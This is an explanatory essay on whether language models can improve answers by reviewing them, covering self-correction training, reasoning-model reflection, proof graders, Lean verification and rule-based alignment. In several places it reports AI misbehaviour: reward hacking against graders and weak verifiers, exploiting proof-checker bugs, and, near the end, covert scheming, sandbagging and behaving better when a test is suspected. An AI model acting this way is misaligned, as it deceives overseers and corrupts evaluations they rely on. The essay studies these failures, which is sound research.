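If *a* is 0.8, the model starts with 80 of 100 questions right. If review breaks 5% of those, the model loses four, so it has to fix more than four of the 20 wrong answers, or over 20%, to improve its score. At this starting accuracy, *c* must be more than four times *b*. For a model that starts at 50%, *c* only has to exceed *b*, but for one that starts at 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as large. The same values of *b* and *c* can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. Using an answer key to limit review to wrong answers makes *b* zero, so even a tiny chance of fixing an error produces a gain.

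A model can be better than chance at spotting its errors and still become less accurate when it revises its answers. For example, a model that replaces 40% of its wrong answers with right ones and 15% of its right answers with wrong ones clearly has some ability to tell them apart. But if it starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it gains eight and loses 12, so its accuracy falls to 76%.

### Training a model to correct itself

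In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to improve both probabilities through training. They first gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After each solution, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

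They first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own work. One method, STaR, used examples in which the model had successfully corrected itself. Another, Pair-SFT, put a wrong solution together with a separate right solution to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. In this table, the last two columns, worked out from their figures, give *c* and *b* in per cent:

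| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong answers fixed (*c*) | Right answers broken (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

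Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why fine-tuning failed. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. In a programming experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after Pair-SFT, up from 47.3%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it reviewed its own programs. Second, models learned to make few changes or none, as in the Pair-SFT row with two zeros.

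Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't solve the second. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving a poor first answer or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. Training led to repetition. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow.

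The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages repetition in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't simply improve the first answer and repeat it, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive constant.

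With α set to 2 for illustration, the rewards are:

| First attempt → second attempt | First reward | Second reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also makes reward hacking possible, because a model gets more reward for making a mistake and fixing it than for being right twice. In mathematics there was no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. In programming, first-attempt accuracy was 1.3 points lower after SCoRe training than before, but that is only about two problems out of 164.

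In one published example of a successful correction, the model was asked for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but said that 192 leaves remainder 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying. That gave 24, which is easier to divide by 7, and the model correctly found the remainder, 3.

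SCoRe's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in the effect of review, which went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Most of this improvement came from a 14.4-point drop in the share of all problems on which review made a right answer wrong. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% accuracy without any review, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's final 64.4%. The benefit of review was larger on HumanEval, where it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

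The model gets no outside help at test time, but its better judgement about when to change an answer came from the marks an automatic checker gave every attempt during training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of review, and further rounds may help less.

### Reflection in reasoning models

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and proper formatting, but the model began to recheck its work without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its answers also grew steadily longer during training and that it began to try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In the best-known example, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

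In the example, the model goes back to the beginning and repeats the same squaring step, and the published text stops before it reaches an answer. The example therefore doesn't show a model catching its own mistake, though it became famous for that. Accuracy and reflection rose together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The reasoning was also hard to read, because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward made the chain of thought more readable but slightly reduced performance.

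Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) measured what happens after a reasoning model reaches its first answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers then compared each answer with the one before it.

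The answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time. For most models, fewer than 2% of the steps from one answer to the next corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how useful review is, because most reviews start from an answer that is already right. If 80% of a model's first answers are correct and review adds three percentage points, review must have fixed at least 15% of the wrong answers. Review also produced a net gain without an answer key, which it didn't do for the models of 2023. The study counts only changes made after the first complete answer, so a mistake the model corrects partway through that answer counts towards first-answer accuracy instead.

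Kang and colleagues also found that models produced more successive answers on easy problems than on hard ones. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut its output by 49.4% on MATH500 but only 23.2% on the harder 2025 AIME, yet accuracy fell less on MATH500, by 3.0 points compared with 5.8. The model still wrote more after its first answer on the AIME, about 5,300 tokens per problem compared with 2,800 on MATH500, but a larger share of its output on easy problems went into confirming what it had already found.

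### What models learn from examples of reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long, reflective solutions works so well if reflection rarely changes an answer. They cut solutions off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth appearance of an answer, then fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one, even though the six-answer set covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

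Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points for a 7B model and 4.6 points for a 32B model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The researchers also varied the share of training examples in which the model corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. This did not consistently change the chance of correcting an error, which stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% per attempt. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that a fine-tuned model can imitate the text of a correction without learning when one is needed.

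### Shallow checks and deeper ones

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when they check an answer. They sorted more than 277,000 reasoning steps, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, into 17 types. Most reflection was simple monitoring, in which the models checked their work for errors. The models much less often examined the cause of a failure or changed their strategy as a result.

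Checks after the first answer did little. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing only the formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. A passage that begins "let me double-check" and ends "yes, that's correct" is therefore weak evidence that the model checked anything.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the solution off after that answer and used instructions and examples to prompt a fuller review. The model had to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened had it acted differently, and adjust its strategy. This review corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

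That is a high rate for problems on which the usual check had failed, but it gives only *c*. The researchers used the answer key to choose 62 wrong answers, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same prompt would break a right answer. Asking a model to explain an error may also suggest that there is one. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.3% of the study's MATH problems right. At that level, a review that fixes 69% of errors lowers accuracy if it breaks more than about 2.7% of right answers. On the study's AIME problems, where the model scored 87.0%, the limit is about 10%. The researchers also didn't compare the prompt with starting again from the same point, which would have fixed some of the 62 by chance.

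Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, did include a plain retry. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. Each question on the test has a wrong answer that seems obvious. In a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

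Only 23.0% of the first questions passed. For each failure, the model wrote an explanation and advice for itself, then tried again. The pass rate rose to 44.1%, but it could not have fallen, because the models were told which questions had failed and kept the ones that had passed.

When a second attempt failed, it usually had the same kind of fault as the first. This was true of 88.8% of failures after a plain retry and about 84% of failures after the model had reflected on the fault. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others. The grading was imperfect, since three models acted as judges, any one of them could reject a question, and their agreement with human reviewers was only moderate. But the same judges graded both kinds of second attempt, so imperfect grading doesn't easily explain why reflection made so little difference.

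Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on one, MiniMax-M2, and found that its self-monitoring was more effective.

### When to stop reviewing

A developer can avoid much of the computation used for review by stopping it early. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had reached an answer and another to predict from the question alone whether further review was likely to help. Depending on the prediction, they stopped the solution at its first or third answer. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. A milder setting reduced token use by 12% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

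Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that when a model was about to reaffirm something it had already got right, it tended to give the opening word, such as "wait", a lower probability than it did before other kinds of reflection. They blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold, though the model could still begin a check with another word. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy.

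Another option is to stop revising once the model confirms its answer. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model criticise and revise its answer until it replied "CONFIRMED" or reached a fixed limit. It confirmed its answer before the limit on 82–88% of questions. This process raised accuracy by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 14.2 points on MATH, but made no clear difference on 100 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

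The large gain on MATH is consistent with this condition. Only 26.2% of the model's first answers were correct, so review would help as long as *c* was more than about 0.36 times *b*. But that starting score is low, as Gemini 1.5 Flash scored twice as much on its MATH problems in 2024. Some of the gain may come from finishing or reformatting poor first answers, as in the *Self-Refine* writing task, rather than from finding errors in the reasoning.

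Yu and colleagues also tried stopping when the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 ended the process after the first answer, because the model nearly always stated high confidence. The model's decision to confirm an answer was more useful for deciding when to stop than its stated confidence.

### Review or more samples

Each review uses computing power that could be used to solve the problem again from scratch. The usual alternative is to sample several solutions and take the most common final answer. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one round of review took three calls to the model and lowered GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 75.1%. With an earlier version of the same model, a majority vote among three independent answers raised the score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

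Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Debate still beat a single answer, but they argue that this was because it worked as a kind of vote. Debate can also spread a mistake from one copy to another, which can't happen when answers are sampled independently.

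In SCoRe, reviewing answers before voting worked better than voting alone, because the model had learned when to leave an answer unchanged. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 attempts, reviewing each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Review can therefore add to the gains from voting, provided that it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

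For reasoning models, the choice between review and voting depends on the available compute. In the models Kang and colleagues studied, the text after the first answer was at most about as long as one more first attempt. A single extra sample is little use for voting, because two answers that disagree leave a tie, so review, which gains 1.4 to 3.5 points, may be the better use of that compute. With more compute, voting can add much more. A vote among 16 samples raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

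Voting fails when most samples share the same mistake. It also requires short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so a system that writes proofs can't count votes and needs a grader that can judge the argument.

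## Training a model to grade its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, looks for faults in them and scores the result. It reached gold-medal level on the problems of two olympiads. The hard part was deciding what to reward, because a model that grades its own proofs can learn to score them too highly.

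### Why a final answer is not enough

Checking the final answer can't show whether a proof is valid. If a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, every attempt ends with that statement, whether or not the argument supports it. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model can find the right number by a search that proves nothing. Shao and colleagues add that models trained on final answers judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious logical flaws.

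### A grader, and a grader for the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. For the divisibility problem, the scale could work like this:

- **1:** The proof factors n³ − n into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). It points out that among three consecutive numbers at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3.
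- **0.5:** The proof has the same factors but gives no reason why their product is a multiple of 6.
- **0:** The proof tests n = 1 to 10 and concludes that the pattern continues.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a score. It learns by reinforcement learning with this reward:

grader's reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − mathematicians' score|)

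The format term is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0 receives half the reward.

The list of faults has no effect on this reward. The grader could give the middle proof 0.5 on the mistaken grounds that the factors are wrong and still receive the full reward. A prover that relied on the report would change a correct step and leave the gap unfixed.

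Mathematicians therefore also scored some of the grader's reports, judging whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a meta-grader on these judgements and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-grader's score, so inventing a fault now lowered the grader's reward even when it scored the proof correctly. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate. But the meta-grader measured this rise, and the grader had been trained to get high scores from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

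### Rewarding the prover for admitting a flaw

At first the prover trained on the grader's score alone. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found faults. They then changed the reward to cover both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

assessment score = (1 − |prover's own score − grader's score|) × meta-grader's score

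Suppose that the prover submits the test of ten cases and the grader scores it 0. If the prover admits that ten cases don't prove the general claim and gives itself 0, its assessment score is 1 and its reward is 0.24. If it claims a complete proof, it gets nothing. The table assumes that the meta-grader gives full marks to any assessment that matches the grader's score:

| Proof | Grader's score | Reward for admitting the flaw | Reward for claiming full marks |
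|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Small gap | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 at most |
| Fatal flaw that both graders miss | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A correct proof with a matching assessment earns 1.00, so the prover scores higher by repairing a flaw than by reporting it. The incentive to express doubt accurately is weaker. If the prover estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being right and a 40% chance of being worthless, claiming full marks earns an average assessment score of 0.6, while assessing the proof at 0.5 earns at most 0.5.

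In the last row, the prover loses 0.24 by reporting a flaw that the graders missed. The scheme rewards agreement with the graders, so it rewards honesty only when they are right.

### Contest results

Shao and colleagues first compared single attempts by DeepSeekMath-V2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, at about the level of China's national high-school mathematics league. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the other two models in all five areas of mathematics tested. However, DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs, which favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to get high scores from that grader.

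They then let the model revise its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It read its previous proof and assessment and tried to fix the faults, stopping when it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 final proofs, its choices were much better than the average. Models in earlier studies of unaided review often made their answers worse, but this one had been trained to grade proofs. The same grader as before supplied the scores.

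For full contests, the researchers used a much larger search. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 assessments of each proof. In each round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight assessments and wrote a revision for every pair, 512 in all. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
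|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant had scored 90. Because people judged these proofs, they are much better evidence than the earlier tests. The researchers don't give single-attempt scores for the three contests, so we can't tell how many of the points came from revision.

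Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks makes a weak grader much stricter. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. This assumes that the checks fail independently, and if the grader doesn't recognise that kind of flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. The rule also rejects more sound proofs. A grader that wrongly objects to a sound proof in 1% of checks would reject almost half of all sound proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies the same rule with only eight checks, using a grader that also trained against a meta-grader. That grader beat GPT-5.5 at judging proofs from a held-out set.

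### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, tried a simpler scheme that needs no learned grader:

1. The model attempts a task, and an automatic check marks the result right or wrong.
2. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
3. It tries again with the reflection in view.
4. If the retry succeeds, training rewards the tokens of the reflection. All other tokens get an advantage of zero, including those of the correct answer.

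The researchers, who work at the company Writer, wanted the model to learn how to reflect instead of memorising solutions. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to choose a software function and fill in its inputs, which the check compared with an answer key. The other was Countdown, where a typical problem is to make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. One solution is (23 × 4 − 73) × 4, and a program can confirm it without knowing the answer in advance. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models:

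| Task and model | First try, before | After retry, before | First try, trained | After retry, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Functions, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Functions, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |

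Across all the trained models, accuracy after a retry rose by an average of 9.0 points for function calls and 16.0 points for Countdown. The two 7B models slightly outperformed untrained 72B models from the same families.

Most of the improvement appeared on the first try, before the model had reflected. First-try accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points for function calls and 12.3 for Countdown, even though training never rewarded a first try. Scores on general mathematics and knowledge tests hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-7B lost about two points on both GSM8K and MATH. These results don't support Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. The reflections may have taught the models details of the task, such as the rule that Countdown solutions must use every number once.

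The retries also became more useful. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed 15.5% of its failures, up from 4.5%. But the comparison did not include retries without a reflection, and the models retried only answers that the check had marked wrong, so retrying could not lower accuracy. The method also needs a model that can already do the task to some extent. Llama-3.2-3B learned to correct itself on Countdown but not on function calls.

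*R³L* (2026), a later, similar scheme, adds supervised fine-tuning on verified corrections. Without this fine-tuning, models in such schemes became worse at reflecting as training went on.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Countdown solutions can be checked exactly because they are short arithmetic calculations. A proof assistant can check proofs exactly too, if they are written in its formal language. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel needs no training data, and a persuasive style doesn't affect its result. Formal proving was already competitive with proving in prose in 2025, when Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO problems with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose.

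Proof assistants checked the most important AI proofs of 2026. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, Alpöge had found it by working with Claude and published it only as Lean code, with no accompanying paper. The code runs to 17 million lines, far more than a referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

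1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of these checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Nobody had to understand the argument to establish that it was correct.

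The first and third grounds matter because a kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3) for all of Lean's natural numbers. That statement is false because those numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model trained against Lean could exploit a slip like this by proving an easier statement than its developers intended.

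About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and in roughly 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals, which were due to a sign error. None of the three papers had Lean code.

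In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) points out that there are two proofs, only one of which has a Lean version so far. Lean has confirmed one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also include a proof that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

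Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs, so it needs checking too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. People began to worry that a model told to prove something might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker's method can never accept a false theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, cautions that Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and that the compiler that builds con-leche could still contain bugs. A second version in another programming language guards against compiler bugs. Lean therefore also checks its checkers, but it does so with proofs and independent programs, while DeepSeek's meta-grader adds another learned judgement.

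### What keeps the grader and the prover apart

In each round of training, DeepSeek's researchers trained the grader first and then started the prover from a copy of it. The next grader started from a model that combined grading and proving skills. The grader is therefore likely to miss the same kinds of mistakes that the prover misses.

Training against a weak grader can reinforce wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small example in which a model must replace every digit in a string, but the grader checks only the end of the answer. A response that gets just the end right earns the same reward as a fully correct one. The paper proposes auditing some answers with true labels during training.

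Shao and colleagues updated their grader with new proofs that it found hard to judge. At first, mathematicians labelled these proofs with the help of faults the grader had listed. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

1. The grader writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-grader reviews each report of a fault several times, and a majority has to confirm it.
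3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

The meta-grader has to confirm each reported fault, which protects well against invented faults but much less against missed ones. If none of the reports mentions a proof's flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next grader trains on it as an example of a correct proof. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

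Model graders make some of the same mistakes. In one comparison in *LeanPRM* (2026), all four systems mislabelled the same 26 proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges often gave partial credit to sound proofs of the wrong statement. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one such proof a quarter of the marks while noting that the proof did not apply to the question, whereas human experts gave it zero.

A developer can also keep the prover and grader separate by using a grader that never changes. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small prover against GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model that scored proofs with a rubric. A fixed grader's standards can't shift as the prover trains, but they can't improve either, and the prover can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses throughout training.

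The contests provide the best evidence that DeepSeek's grader had not drifted far. The proofs that passed all 64 checks also satisfied the mathematicians. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own attempt, so a supervisor could learn which steps to distrust. But the three contests had only 24 problems, all of which people had already solved, and nobody has shown that the grader would do as well on open problems.

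The method still needed people to score the first proofs and the grader's reports, and to judge the final results. But they did not have to label new proofs late in training, when the errors are subtle and take experts longest to find.

### Subjects without a checker

Lean can help even with proofs written in ordinary prose. *LeanPRM* trained a grader on 10,264 proofs, counting a proof as correct if its Lean version compiled and a reviewing model confirmed that the prose matched. Most of the information about correctness therefore comes from Lean, although a model still judges whether the two versions match.

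Law, history and policy have no equivalent of Lean, so a grader there would have to learn entirely from people's judgements. One part of DeepSeek's method could still apply, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. A lawyer may miss a misread precedent in a long brief but can quickly check it once a model points it out. This helps only with faults that the model reports, and only where experts agree on what counts as a fault. Mathematicians nearly always agree that a step is missing, but two historians may disagree about whether an argument gives too much weight to one source. A grader trained on one historian's scores would learn that historian's standards.

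## Training a model to reason from written principles

When people disagree about what makes a good answer, a developer can write down a standard and train a model to apply it. Most of these standards cover conduct, such as refusing to help with a burglary, admitting uncertainty or explaining a refusal. These behaviors do not make a calculation more likely to be right, so training can improve a model's conduct without improving its reasoning.

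### Critique, revision and a model's preferences

The method began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their earlier assistant tended to evade difficult requests, and they wanted the new one to explain its objections. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, which they could change without collecting new human labels.

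Training had two phases. In the first, a model that had learned only to be helpful answered harmful requests and then corrected itself. One of the published examples goes like this:

1. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the job.
2. A new prompt asks the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
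3. Another prompt asks for a rewrite. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

The researchers repeated steps 2 and 3 with principles drawn at random, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model judged which one better followed a principle. Suppose one answer to the wifi request explains the objection and the other says only "I can't help with that." If the judge gives the first a 90% chance of being better, 0.9 becomes that answer's training label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, along with human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

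People gave the model an outside standard, which unaided review lacks, but the model still judged what violated it. The finished assistant doesn't refer to the constitution when it answers, so changing a principle means retraining the model.

### Recalling the rules before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a model the text of its rules and have it reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1.

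To make the training examples, OpenAI gave a reasoning model a request together with the relevant part of its safety specification. The model reasoned about the rules and answered, and a judge that could also read the specification picked out the good examples. OpenAI then removed the specification from the prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, a step called context distillation. The model therefore had to recall the rules from its weights. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) describes a similar open method and points out that a chain of thought is much easier to evaluate when the guideline it should follow is known.

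BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains that in the next stage, reinforcement learning, a judge model replaced the human raters used in RLHF and scored each response against the specification. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge at this stage because the model could otherwise have learned to write reasoning that scored well regardless of what it was about to do.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request for illicit information to disguise it. The model decodes the message, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted such tricks better than its earlier model GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving both at once is hard, because a model that refuses more requests to block tricks tends to refuse more harmless ones too. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification, though, since o1 also differs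 from GPT-4o in reasoning at length before it answers.

Other developers have trained models to refuse without teaching them the rules. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward model that had learned from 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe, whereas OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its open model GPT-OSS-20B. Labels like DeepSeek's don't explain why a request is unsafe, so the model has to infer the rule.

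### Tests against covert misbehaviour

A model could also learn rules about its own honesty. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue misaligned goals in secret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a specification against scheming before acting.

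*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the combined rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions may overstate how much the models changed, because the researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Apollo Research cautions that models are getting better at recognising these evaluations as tests of their alignment. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could still deceive people in ordinary use.

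Later training may also weaken the effect. The researchers compared o4-mini after the anti-scheming training with a version that was then trained further on capabilities, but left this comparison out of the paper because they had no time to check it rigorously enough. In one evaluation for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on questions, the number of cases rose from 0 in 600 samples to 14 in 600 after the extra training, and none of the 14 cited the specification. The extra training seems to have led the model to reason more about how it would be graded.

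### Supplying new rules without training

A company that runs a storytelling app for children needs different rules from a hospital, and either may change its rules too often to retrain a model each time. The usual solution is to put the rules in the system prompt. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, add a review:

1. The model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. It scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
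3. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique and a revised answer.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The model lists licensed dealers and gun shows and advises checking local law. It then scores its answer 4 for staying within its role but 2 for considering different cultural perspectives. The revised answer adds that some communities value gun ownership as a tradition while others put safety and stricter rules first.

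Bell and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 500 prompts, each with its own constitution. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and a score of 1 or 2 on a principle counted as a violation. The table gives the violation rate in per cent, first with the constitution in the prompt alone and then with Reflect:

| Model | First constitution | Second constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 → 3.5 | 10.4 → 2.0 |
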